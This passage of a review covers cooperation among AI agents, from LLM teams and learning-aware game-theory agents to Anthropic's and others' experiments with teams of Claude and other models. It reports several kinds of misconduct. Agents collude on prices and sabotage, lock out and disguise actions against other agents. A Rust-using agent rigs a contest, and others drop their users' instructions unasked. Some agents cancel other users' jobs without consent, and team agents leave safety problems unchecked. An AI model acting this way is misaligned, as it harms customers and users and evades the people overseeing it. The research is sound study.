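| Perfect selection among members' separate answers | 59.0 | 79.6 |
| Team with learned strategies | 66.7 | 72.8 |
| Perfect selection among the team's solutions | 75.2 | 87.9 |

In mathematics and physics, the team scored 66.7 percent, which was higher than the share of problems that at least one member had solved alone. On one problem, all three members began with wrong answers. o3-mini had found the right method but counted five prime factors instead of six. DeepSeek corrected the count, Claude checked it, and the team reached the right answer, 3,840.

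The comparison with perfect selection has a weakness, though. The imaginary judge chose from one answer per member, while the team ran up to ten discussions. Extra attempts would sometimes produce new correct answers even if the members never spoke. A stricter test would let the judge choose from as many separate attempts as the team made.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from learning. Pappu and colleagues ran the starting strategy once per problem, while the learned strategies had more attempts and a final judge. Running the starting strategy ten times with the same judge would show what the learned roles added. The mixture of models mattered in mathematics and physics. Three copies of o3-mini using the same strategies scored 10.7 points lower than the mixed team, and also lower than a single o3-mini that played all the roles in turn.

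The strategies carried over to problems the team had not trained on. On the 2026 edition of the mathematics competition, the team scored 71.2 percent, while its strongest member scored 42.2 percent. The researchers used older models because stronger ones solve nearly everything on several of these benchmarks, leaving little room for teamwork to help.

### Recognising a correct argument

The knowledge-and-logic team produced at least one correct solution for 87.9 percent of questions but gave the right final answer for only 72.8 percent. To benefit from a correct solution, a team must be able to tell it from a convincing mistake.

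Psychologists who study human groups call this property of a task demonstrability. To measure it, Pappu and colleagues showed ten small language models from outside the teams pairs of solutions, one correct and one wrong, and counted how often the models chose the correct one. Teams tended to gain more over their strongest members on benchmarks where these scores were higher. Across eight benchmarks, the rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly.

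This method depends on both the members and the judge recognizing a correct idea. During the discussion, a member with a correct idea has to persuade the others, or at least keep them from discarding it. Afterwards, the judge has to select a solution that contains it. A counting error in a proof is easy to point out, so one member can correct another's work. But when a question depends on an obscure fact, the members may have no way to settle their disagreement, and a confident majority can persuade the only member who was right to change their answer.

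This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a correlation across only eight benchmarks, which doesn't establish a cause. The outside models were also poor judges. Guessing would give a score of 0.5, and they scored between 0.51 and 0.56 on six of the eight benchmarks. Their highest score was 0.69, on the 2026 competition, where the team also gained most. Their lowest was 0.42, on physics questions, where they preferred the wrong solution more often than not. Room for improvement could also explain part of the pattern, since the team gained least on the three benchmarks where its strongest member already scored above 70 percent.

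### Did the role emerge, or did someone design it?

Roles can be partly designed and partly learned. Wang and colleagues required agents to have distinct roles, but training determined what those roles were. Pappu and colleagues supplied a format with space for roles, and a language model filled it in. By the time of the test, the auditor's job was a fixed instruction, but members could still work out how to divide a particular problem during the discussion. Under one learned strategy, members suggest different methods and share them out, but the strategy doesn't specify the methods.

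Avalon-M1 tracked how roles changed during training. It made one agent the chief executive, gave it tools for hiring up to eight specialists, and penalised teams that hired too few. The split between boss and staff was therefore designed, but the chief executive chose the job titles. In software-building tasks, the share of hires titled lead engineer rose from about 1 to 11 percent. The share of teams in which one member reviewed another's work rose from 40 to 67 percent.

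Giving an agent a title doesn't necessarily give it a distinct role, as the Leader and Follower with their coloured balls showed. The lead engineers, however, did behave differently from their colleagues. They made twice as many tool calls that directly advanced the work and spent 6.5 percent of their calls on coordination, compared with 31 percent for other specialists. Teammates read a lead's work log 15 times as often as another specialist's. Nobody had told the chief executive to organise teams around one main builder, but the model didn't have to invent the idea, because language models learn from many descriptions of companies and lead engineers. Before reinforcement learning, Zarov and colleagues had also trained it on 38,374 examples produced by another model.

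A role's spread during training doesn't prove that it is useful. With eight specialists, the trained model beat its single-agent version on 12 of 16 benchmarks and scored an average of 3.6 points higher across all 16, but organisations didn't help on the coding benchmarks. Assigned roles and a chief executive changed little in software projects by teams of Claude agents. A direct test would be to forbid the chief executive from hiring leads, keep the number of agents and the computing budget the same, and see whether the team does worse.

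## Cooperation between learners with conflicting interests

Every agent in an Avalon-M1 team received the same credit, so none gained by leaving the work to others. Agents with separate rewards often do. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell in the table gives agent 1's payoff first.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
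|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Agent 1 defects | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Cooperating takes 1 from the agent that does it and gives the other agent 2. If agent 1 cooperates with probability p and agent 2 with probability q, their expected payoffs are

V₁ = 2q − p and V₂ = 2p − q

### Why ordinary learners end up defecting

Agent 1 does better by lowering p, whatever q is. A learner that treats its partner as a fixed part of the world therefore learns to defect. Its partner does the same, and both end up with 0 when they could each have had 1.

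Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile, because each agent can respond to what the other did. An agent that plays tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. With a discount factor of 0.96, always cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner yields a return of 25, while always defecting yields 2 in the first round and nothing afterwards. Reciprocity would therefore benefit both agents. But mutual defection is also stable, since an agent that cooperates with a permanent defector loses 1 each time.

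To see why learning tends towards defection, suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability x if agent 2 cooperated in the previous round, and with probability y if agent 2 defected. Agent 2 ignores the past and cooperates with probability q. Agent 1 then cooperates with probability p = xq + y(1 − q), and agent 2's average payoff is

V₂ = 2p − q = 2y + [2(x − y) − 1]q

Agent 2 gains from cooperating more only if x − y is greater than ½, so agent 1 has to be much more likely to cooperate after agent 2 cooperates than after it defects. Untrained agents don't do this. If x, y and q all start at ½, agent 2 loses by cooperating more, so it learns to defect. Agent 1 loses as much by raising x as by raising y, so it learns to cooperate less after either move instead of reciprocating.

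In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained 50 pairs of ordinary learners whose policies could depend on both agents' last moves. The pairs averaged 0.02 per round on the scale of the table above, which adds 2 to each of the paper's payoffs without changing the game.

Ordinary learners can sometimes do better if defection also damages their environment. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed a prisoner's dilemma of this kind in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*. When agents gave enough weight to future rewards, a moderate amount of random exploration kept them from settling on defection. This helped preserve the prosperous environment and made cooperation more valuable.

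### Anticipating the other agent's next lesson

Foerster and colleagues proposed a learning rule called LOLA. An ordinary agent adjusts its policy weights θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), taking its partner's weights θ₂ as given. A LOLA agent instead tries to do well after its partner's next learning step:

maximize V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

Here ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to the partner's weights, and η is the size of the partner's step. Because Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, agent 1 can change what its partner learns. For small steps, the resulting update is

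δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

where δ is agent 1's own step size. The first term is ordinary learning. The second combines how much agent 1 gains when its partner's policy changes with how agent 1's policy affects that change.

In the example with x, y and q, agent 2's next step is Δq = η[2(x − y) − 1]. Raising x makes this step more cooperative, and raising y makes it less so. At the starting point, agent 1 gains 2 for each unit increase in q, so the second term adds 4η to the slope for x and subtracts 4η from the slope for y. If η is 0.5, the slope for x changes from −0.5 to 1.5, and the slope for y changes from −0.5 to −2.5. Agent 1 now learns to return cooperation and to withhold it after a defection. This works only because the game repeats. In a single round, agent 2 does better by defecting whatever agent 1 does, and the second term is zero.

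Pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat. The table shows average payoffs per round for several pairings, again with 2 added. A second-order LOLA agent assumes that its partner uses LOLA rather than ordinary learning.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 1's payoff | Agent 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| LOLA | Ordinary | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| LOLA | LOLA | 0.96 | 0.96 |
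| LOLA | Second-order LOLA | 0.86 | 0.83 |

An agent gains by switching from ordinary learning to LOLA, whether its partner uses ordinary learning or LOLA. Agents that tried to exploit a LOLA agent by anticipating its learning gained nothing further, but Foerster and colleagues tested this only with agents that learn by following gradients.

"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" (LOLA) tested agents in the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent move around a grid collecting coins. An agent gets 1 point for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. If both agents collect coins regardless of colour, they average zero points. Ordinary learners did this, while about 80 percent of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour.

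These LOLA agents could read their partner's weights, which a rival's agent would be unlikely to reveal. When they had to estimate the weights from their partner's behaviour, the share fell to about 60 percent. LOLA also assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, which is false whenever two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) describes the result as "arrogant" behaviour, because each agent acts as if it could shape the other without adapting in return.

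### How extortion turns into cooperation

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) removed the need to see the partner's weights or calculate second derivatives. In the paper's experiments, an ordinary learner remembers only the current game and updates its weights after each batch of games. A learning-aware agent's policy reads the history of many games in a row, so the agent can observe its partner learning from one game to the next. It is trained to maximize its total reward over the whole series.

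The difficulty is to give each action the right credit. Suppose the agents play B games in parallel, and the ordinary learner then updates its weights using all of them. An action in one game affects the rest of that game directly. Through the partner's update, it also slightly affects every later game in the whole batch. The policy gradient therefore multiplies ∇ log π for each action by

(1/B) × (reward still to come in this game + later reward in all B games)

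and adds up the results over the batch. If B is 100, the current game counts once and the later rewards of all 100 games count too. An earlier method called M-FOS gave the current game too much weight, which hid the small effect on the partner's learning. The new gradient is unbiased, meaning that estimates from sampled games average out to the true one.

The researchers then used the prisoner's dilemma to work out why learning-aware agents cooperate. Against an ordinary learner, these agents use what game theorists call extortion instead of cooperating. In the earlier example, suppose agent 1 sets x at 0.6 and y at 0. Since x − y is greater than ½, agent 2 keeps gaining by cooperating more, until it cooperates every time. Agent 1 then averages 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 per round, while agent 2 averages only 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. Learning-aware agents discovered policies of this kind even when they started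 out always defecting.

Two extortioners do badly against each other. Suppose both start by cooperating, then cooperate 60 percent of the time after the other cooperates and never after the other defects. Cooperation soon dies out, and with a discount factor of 0.96 each earns a return of about 2.4. Either agent could raise its return to about 2.7 by always cooperating after the other cooperates, and if both did so they would each earn 25. Meulemans and colleagues found that extortion policies turned into cooperative ones when two learning-aware agents trained together.

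Learning-aware agents need to play against both ordinary learners and each other to reach cooperation. Playing ordinary learners leads them away from defection and towards extortion, and playing each other leads them from extortion to cooperation. In groups that contained only learning-aware agents, all of them kept defecting, because none could watch a partner learn and discover how its own behaviour affected what the partner learned.

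This account also explains LOLA's success. A LOLA agent simulates an ordinary learner that starts from its partner's actual policy. If the agent looks only a few learning steps ahead, the simulated learner still behaves much like the real partner, so the agent faces both pressures at once. When LOLA agents looked 20 steps ahead, the simulated learner drifted too far from the real one, and the agents tried to extort each other and earned little.

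Neural-network agents trained with the new gradient behaved as the analysis predicted, even though they weren't told which kind of partner they faced. Groups trained with M-FOS ended up defecting. The experiments also included a two-player version of Clean Up, a game in which apples grow faster when a nearby river is clean. Cleaning takes time away from eating, so each player would like the other to do it. Players can also "zap" each other, which freezes the victim for a while. Learning-aware agents got ordinary learners to clean more and zap less. When paired with each other, learning-aware agents shared the cleaning more fairly and earned more than agents trained by rival methods.

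### Working out the partner during the game

Two years later, much of the same group found a simpler method, described in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026). It drops the ordinary learners and the histories that span many games. Each agent plays half its games with another learning agent and half with a partner that follows a fixed policy. That policy consists of five random probabilities, one for the first move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. A game lasts 100 rounds, and nothing identifies the partner.

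To do well, an agent has to infer from the moves so far what sort of partner it has, and respond accordingly. Its weights don't change during the game, so it adapts using only its memory. Other agents can extort an agent that adapts this way within a single game, just as they can extort an ordinary learner over many games. The agent therefore plays the role of the ordinary learner during each game, while the updates to its weights between games play the role of the learning-aware agent.

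Weis and colleagues tested each step separately. Agents trained only with the random partners learned to identify a new partner and find the best response to it during the game. When the researchers froze one of these agents and trained another against it, the second agent learned to extort the first. When they then trained two extorting agents together, both moved towards cooperation.

Two changes to the full method led to mutual defection instead. One was leaving out the random partners, which removed the need to adapt. The other was telling each agent its partner's policy, or that the partner was another learner. An agent that already knows this has no reason to watch what its partner does, so the partner can't influence it by behaving differently.

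Weis and colleagues tried two learning algorithms with the full recipe, and cooperation emerged with both. However, pairs of extortioners trained with one of them, a standard method, sometimes fell back into defection. So far the evidence comes only from small networks playing the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers expect the approach to scale because language models also adapt to what they read without changing their weights, and they train on text by many different people.

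*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trains language models with Advantage Alignment, a method based on the older idea of shaping a partner's learning. The method adds a term to the ordinary policy gradient. If the agent has done worse than expected so far, this term makes actions that benefit its partner less likely. The effect resembles tit-for-tat, but the term is derived from how the partner learns rather than written by hand as a rule.

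### Changing the rewards

Designers can also make selfish behaviour less attractive. The simplest way is to add the other agent's payoff to each agent's own. Mutual cooperation is then worth 2 to each agent, one-sided cooperation 1 and mutual defection 0, so each agent does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

A preference for fairness works differently. With payoffs r₁ and r₂, an agent that dislikes inequality receives

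r₁ − α max(r₂ − r₁, 0) − β max(r₁ − r₂, 0)

where α penalizes being behind and β penalizes being ahead. Exploiting a cooperator is now worth 2 − 3β, which is less than the 1 from mutual cooperation if β is above ⅓. But cooperating with a defector is worth −1 − 3α, which is still worse than 0. A fair-minded pair can therefore maintain cooperation once it has begun, but may never begin.

Agents can also encourage cooperation by rewarding each other. In one earlier scheme, they exchange tokens of a fixed value, which must be at least 1 to secure cooperation in this game. If every payoff is ten times as large, the same tokens no longer suffice, although the dilemma hasn't changed. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) found that rescaling the payoffs also broke a method in which agents learn how much to reward each other.

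Their own method, DRIVE, transfers reward between agents based on differences in their rewards. An agent that has just done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbour. The neighbour subtracts this from its own recent average, and the difference is added to the first agent's reward and taken from the neighbour's. Suppose a defector gets 2 and its victim has been averaging −1. The difference is −3, so the defector ends up with −1 and the victim with 2. This swap removes the advantage of defecting. Two agents that always cooperate both average 1, so they transfer nothing. Altmann and colleagues prove that DRIVE makes cooperation individually rational in any prisoner's dilemma, whatever the scale of the payoffs, but they don't prove that agents will learn to cooperate. The scheme also depends on agents reporting honestly, since a defector that reported nothing would keep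 its gains.

All these methods use other agents' rewards, which a self-driving car, for example, can't read from a rival manufacturer's car. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) have each agent learn to predict its own reward from its observations and actions. During training, the agent also receives the other agents' observations and actions, and predicts what it would have earned in their place. It then uses these estimates in an ordinary prosocial or fairness preference.

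In one of their games, Escape Room, five agents are locked in. If three pull a lever, at a penalty of 1 each, the door opens and any agent standing at it gets 10, so the best possible total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17. Ordinary learners never pulled the lever and earned nothing. The best agents with estimated rewards reached 17, as did agents that could see the true rewards. An agent that has left through the door once has learned what leaving is worth, and can recognise the benefit to another agent.

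In a five-player version of Clean Up, prosocial agents that saw the true rewards ate the most apples as a group, 1,530, but the two poorest agents did 96 percent of the cleaning and the poorest ate nothing. Agents that preferred fairness and used estimated rewards ate about 12 percent fewer apples in total, but each did about a fifth of the cleaning and got about a fifth of the apples.

These fairer agents also estimated what the others would earn in future. Without these estimates, an agent that has just cleaned the river looks poor, even though apples will soon grow for it. The comparison agents with a fairness preference made no such estimates, which probably explains much of the difference. But when agents could see only part of the map, their estimates became misleading, and including fairness in the reward made cooperation collapse. A prosocial version that used the estimates to adjust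 the policy update rather than the reward still worked.

Accurate estimates also require the agents to have similar rewards. When two of the five agents valued apples twice as much as the other three did, agents using the new methods still divided the return more evenly than agents with access to the true rewards. In Commons Harvest, where agents must leave enough apples for the trees to recover, agents with access to the true rewards achieved the highest totals.

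### Does rewarding kindness explain it?

Foerster and colleagues criticized earlier algorithms for having reciprocity coded by hand rather than learned. The same objection applies to prosocial rewards. If a designer rewards an agent for other agents' gains, its helpful behavior doesn't show how selfish learners might come to cooperate.

This is right as a point about explanation, but agents rewarded for kindness still have much to learn. No reward in Clean Up specifies who should clean or when, and depending on how the agents cared about others, they either shared the work or split into eaters and cleaners. A developer who wants cooperative agents may also not mind where the cooperation comes from.

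The alternative explanations also depend on design choices. Foerster and colleagues built in the look-ahead, Meulemans and colleagues put ordinary learners in the group, and Weis and colleagues chose the random partners. But these conditions explain more than a reward for kindness does, because none of them directly rewards an agent for another agent's welfare. Of the three, varied partners are the easiest to imagine arising without a designer.

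Developers control only their own agents, so those agents may meet partners that exploit them. An agent that values everyone's reward may keep cooperating with such a partner, whereas an agent that reciprocates will stop.

### Testing with strangers

A group of agents that always cooperate can score highly in training without any of them having learned to handle a defector. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, built a set of tests for this weakness. Agents train in a game and then play it with unfamiliar "background" agents. In some tests the background agents are a minority, which shows whether they disrupt the group's cooperation. In others they are the majority, and the trained agents have to pick up their customs. In the game Clean Up, for example, one background agent cleans only if others are cleaning.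 A third kind of test fills the game with copies of a single agent, which exposes agents that depend on others to do a particular job.

The first version had 21 games and more than 80 tests. The researchers trained three algorithms on individual rewards and, except in games of pure conflict, also trained prosocial versions on a shared reward. In Stag Hunt, two of the prosocial versions did about as well in training as the selfish ones but scored closer to random play when paired with strangers. They had practised only with other cooperators, and defectors exploited them. In Clean Up, though, selfish agents left the river dirty, and only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random. Agents therefore need to adjust how much they cooperate depending on the partners they meet.

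The main score counts only the agents under test. Leibo and colleagues also measured how well the strangers did, which matters because agents can cooperate at others' expense, as sellers do when they agree to keep prices high.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) still tested agents in familiar games with unfamiliar partners. A later contest based on the suite attracted 23 teams, according to *Beyond the high score* (2025). The newest suite for games of this kind, *OpenSocialJax* (2026), tests whether agents adapt socially while their environment changes.

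*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 contest in which language-model agents haggled over fruit, organised strikes and negotiated alliances between villages, all in text. Twenty-five teams wrote instructions and supporting code for the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. In scenarios the teams hadn't seen, the average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible score) to 1 (the best). Only five agents clearly beat a simple "rational" baseline. Several teams had reported much higher scores during development, and this drop shows why a contest needs unseen scenarios. The model is now old, so these scores are little guide to how well current systems would do.

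More recent tests show that language models may cooperate or defect without responding much to what their partners do. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) put models in groups that had to contribute enough to avert a shared disaster. When scripted partners ensured that every contribution was wasted, no model adopted the best response, which was to give nothing, and two kept giving after the outcome was settled.

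Remembering more past rounds doesn't necessarily make models cooperate more. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), models played the prisoner's dilemma without reasoning first. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 percent of the time when shown one past round and 25 percent when shown 80. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B cooperated almost every time, however many rounds they were shown. Their steady cooperation doesn't show whether they would retaliate against a defector.

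In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models consistently defected in one-off dilemmas. Repeating the game encouraged cooperation, but much less when the co-players varied. Contracts and third-party mediators worked best. For example, suppose both agents in the prisoner's dilemma agree that anyone who defects pays the other 2. Exploiting a cooperator then earns 0 instead of 2, and cooperating with a defector earns 1 instead of −1. Cooperating is then the better choice in a single round, even with a stranger, as long as somebody enforces the contract.

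## Teams of Claude agents on shared work

Contracts worked well in *CoopEval* because something outside the agents enforced them. Agents that share a codebase or a computer often have no outside enforcer, so they have to settle who does what as they work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes experiments on how groups of the company's Claude models handled this. The researchers observed existing models without training them to cooperate. Sonnet models are smaller than Opus models, Mythos is the most capable model in the experiments, and higher version numbers indicate newer models.

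### Searching for flaws in parallel

In one experiment, Anthropic had 45 agents search for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents had identical instructions, a virtual machine each and a shared forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran agents that each searched an assigned section of code and had no contact with one another.

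With Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. Per token, the coordinating agents found about three times as many. But they could search anywhere, while Anthropic had confined the independent agents to the core code, and roughly half of the flaws the coordinating agents found were outside it. If only flaws in the core code count, the coordinating agents found about one and a half times as many per token, and Anthropic regards the two methods as comparable.

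Anthropic also calls the methods largely complementary, because only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. But the independent agents found 21 flaws, so they added only nine to what the coordinating agents had found.

The coordinating agents built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic predicts that teams like this will eventually outdo agents searching independently. But the experiment doesn't show how much the forum contributed, because the coordinating agents were also free to look where flaws were easiest to find. A fairer comparison would give independent agents the same freedom and the same number of tokens.

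### Building a game together

Agents writing a single program depend on each other's work, unlike agents searching for security flaws, where one agent's miss doesn't spoil the others' search. Anthropic tested this kind of work by asking groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Each group had 12 hours, a forum and a shared code repository. To change the game, an agent opened a pull request, a proposal to merge new code into the main version.

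The researchers measured the fraction of pull requests that the agents merged and how much the agents worked on each other's files. An agent's code-sharing score is the average proportion of its files that other agents wrote, with each file weighted by the share the agent wrote itself. For example, an agent that wrote 80 percent of one file and 20 percent of another scores 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. An agent that shares no files scores 0.

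Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents worked on the same files, but their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned those changes. In groups of 80, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively and closed few. The fraction they merged fell steeply as the groups grew. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their work, but largely by avoiding files that other agents were working on. Only Sonnet 5 agents combined a high merge rate with relatively high code sharing, though their sharing was still fairly low.

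Staying out of each other's files is not necessarily a fault, since human programmers often give each part of a project a single owner. Good scores on these measures also did not produce a good game. Every game ran at a speed people couldn't follow, had a baffling interface, and was very hard to learn.

Assigning roles didn't help much either. One version of the instructions told the agents to form teams. Another specified the teams, such as programmers, art directors and play testers, and a third made one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. All three versions produced similar results. The chief executive in Avalon-M1, by contrast, had learned through training how to organise its team.

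Teams also cost more to run. *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), by the testing company Vals AI, compared GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each working alone and as a team, on a software-building benchmark at two levels of reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, and the difference in score was statistically significant in only one of the four comparisons. Setting a single agent to reason for longer may be a better use of the money.

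### The same choice, many times over

Copies of a model with similar instructions tend to act alike, which caused trouble for the identical agents that had to cover two jobs. Claude agents have far more options but still often make the same choices. In an early version of the game project, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked a group to work together while each agent created something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer, which draws scenes by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to each other.

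Agents with the same habits can exhaust a shared resource, which does more harm than a duplicated name. In another experiment, agents managed jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Any one agent could gain by asking more often, but their combined requests overwhelmed the system when they all did so.

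Anthropic suggests that a forum where agents agree on rules might prevent this, if the agents are inclined to use it. The company also expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents will have different histories and developers.

Acting alike can also benefit the agents at other people's expense. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product in a Bertrand game, a standard model of price competition. Each seller bought at the same wholesale price and tried to maximize its own profit. A seller that slightly undercuts the others can take all the customers, so competition should push the price down towards the wholesale price. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

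Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents. They could still see a public board of listed prices, and they matched one another's prices to the penny, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. Matching alone is weaker evidence of collusion than an agreement, because honest competitors may also end up charging the same price, close to cost. The important figure for customers is how far above cost the price settles, which Anthropic does not report.

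### Whom to believe

A group can't act sensibly on what its members know if they trust the wrong source. Anthropic tested this by having a Claude agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it couldn't see. Four scripted scouts each reported part of the truth, and one lied at a fixed rate. The agent had no warning that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest scout's report.

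Newer models generally handled the lies better. When they became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85 percent of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 percent. Anthropic compared the models with a rule of believing every scout and a rule of ignoring any scout that two others had exposed as lying.

The opposite mistake is to ignore someone who is right. Suppose four agents are choosing between two flats. All four know that flat A is cheaper and larger. Each also knows one thing the others don't: A is damp, its roof leaks, its street is noisy, or its lease is about to end. Together these facts favour flat B, but an agent that considers only what everybody knows will choose A. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and human groups often fail at it too. People tend to discuss what they all already know, and they keep their private facts to themselves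 or don't press them once the group seems to agree.

Anthropic gave groups of four agents choices of this kind about hiring, investment and property, with 400 episodes for each model. The agents discussed each choice and then voted. In groups of Mythos 5 agents, a majority voted for the right option about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for the other models. Deciding by a single coin toss would have been right half the time. A single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time, so the models could weigh the evidence, but most groups failed to bring it together or act on it.

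An agent that became more suspicious would do better with the lying scout and worse in the group discussions. Anthropic therefore argues against treating trust as a single setting. Mythos 5 did well in both tests, so a model can improve at one without getting worse at the other. People use institutions such as reputation, courts and peer review to discourage lies while still listening to a lone witness, but agents have few equivalents. According to Anthropic, every model it tested understands in the abstract that sources have their own motives and that agreement isn't proof, but doesn't reliably act on this without a reminder.

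### Three agents with conflicting instructions

Anthropic based another test on behaviour it had seen in real use. Three copies of a model each received instructions to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, on a machine they shared. At first, no copy had any information about the others. Anthropic watched for four hours and ran 120 episodes with each model.

All the models soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage the others' work and protect their own, and the conflict escalated. Some agents shut the others out of the machine, and some disguised their own actions or made them look like another agent's.

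Researchers sorted the outcomes into four kinds: one agent won by force, all but one gave up, all three agreed to a truce, or the conflict was still going on when time ran out. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of episodes. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or ran out of time. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours.

The 98 percent figure describes only how the episodes ended. In some, a Mythos 5 agent locked the others out before later restoring their access and making peace. The agents often reached a truce after one realised that the others had different instructions and were not hostile. They then wrote apologies, cleaned up the harmful code and asked a person to step in.

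Several groups of Mythos 5 agents instead held a contest to see which programming language produced the fastest program. The agent using Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two gave up control of the program. The contest was a commitment in the Cooperative AI agenda's sense, since the losers kept to an agreement that left them worse off. But the losers also dropped the instructions they had been given without asking their users.

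Anthropic suspects that agents need two things to coordinate by themselves. The first is thoughtfulness, which means consistently considering what others believe and want, predicting how they will react, and using this to decide what to do. Anthropic blames the worst escalation, by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, on their repeated failure to consider the other agents' goals. The second concerns autonomy, and Anthropic treats it as an open question. Developers want an agent that can make important decisions and finish a job unsupervised, but it also needs the judgement to stop and defer to a person when its instructions are ambiguous or conflict with someone else's.

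The experiment doesn't separate these two components. Researchers could try to separate them by telling the agents at the start that the others have legitimate but incompatible instructions. If the agents still fought, a failure to imagine the others' goals couldn't be the whole explanation.

Anthropic concludes that coordination doesn't follow automatically from greater intelligence. Its results only partly support this. Mythos 5, its most capable model, did very well in the tests of lying, hidden facts and conflict. But Sonnet 5 managed shared code better than Mythos Preview, and the Mythos models' skill also made them quicker and more successful at locking others out.

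### An agent for each user, or one for everyone

At least two of the three users in that conflict were bound to be disappointed. Most shared resources allow a sensible compromise. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested whether agents find one when each serves a different user. They compared these teams with a single coordinator, an agent that receives every user's request. The study used 77 scenarios and up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four settings:

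- *Computing budget.* Agents for 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget of tokens that is too small for all their jobs.
- *Merge queue.* Four agents each repair a piece of code and need to merge it before a deadline, but they share one or two machines for testing.
- *Clinic.* Between 17 and 52 agents each act for one caller at a fully booked clinic. To fit in an urgent patient, an agent has to move a routine appointment and rebook the patient who held it.
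- *Group orders.* Agents for 4, 8 or 16 people share a food order or a booking, and one person has made a special request.

The table gives the averages for Claude Opus 5. The agents in these teams could send each other messages.

| Setting | What the score measures | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Merge queue | Value merged in time, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
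| Clinic | Urgent patients booked in time, with the moved patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |
| Group orders | Orders or bookings that honoured the request | 88% | 44% |

The reasons differed between settings, and so did the remedies.

In the computing-budget task, many agents never did anything. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 to 10 percent. The OpenAI and Alibaba agents instead overstepped, cancelling or shrinking other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode. Opus 5 never did this. Teams usually scored higher in episodes with such interference than in the same scenario without it, so a high team score doesn't show that the agents treated individual users well.

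Adding a leader with no jobs of its own improved the Claude teams at every size. In teams of four and eight, a leader told to rank jobs strictly by value even beat the coordinator. But the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone, while every leader was told to spend the budget where it would do the most good, so part of the leader's advantage may have come from clearer instructions.

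Jones (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found a similar lack of responsibility in teams that shared tasks such as building software for detecting sepsis and writing consulting proposals. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to check whether the whole system was safe, and more likely to ignore a problem, explain it away or leave it to somebody else. Teams behaved like single agents again when one agent was made responsible for safety or when a coordinator published a written safety specification. Group chat and mutual criticism didn't reliably help.

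In the merge queue with only one testing machine, adding a leader without guidance cut the Opus 5 team's score from 65 to 38 percent. Telling the agents which repairs mattered most, without adding a leader, raised it to 97 percent. Sonnet 5 agents also had to be told to drop the least important repair immediately, which freed the machine for the others. These tests ran only about five times per scenario, but they suggest that the teams mainly lacked an agreed order of priority. Without help, the teams merged two repairs in order of value only 19 to 49 percent of the time, while the coordinator almost always did.

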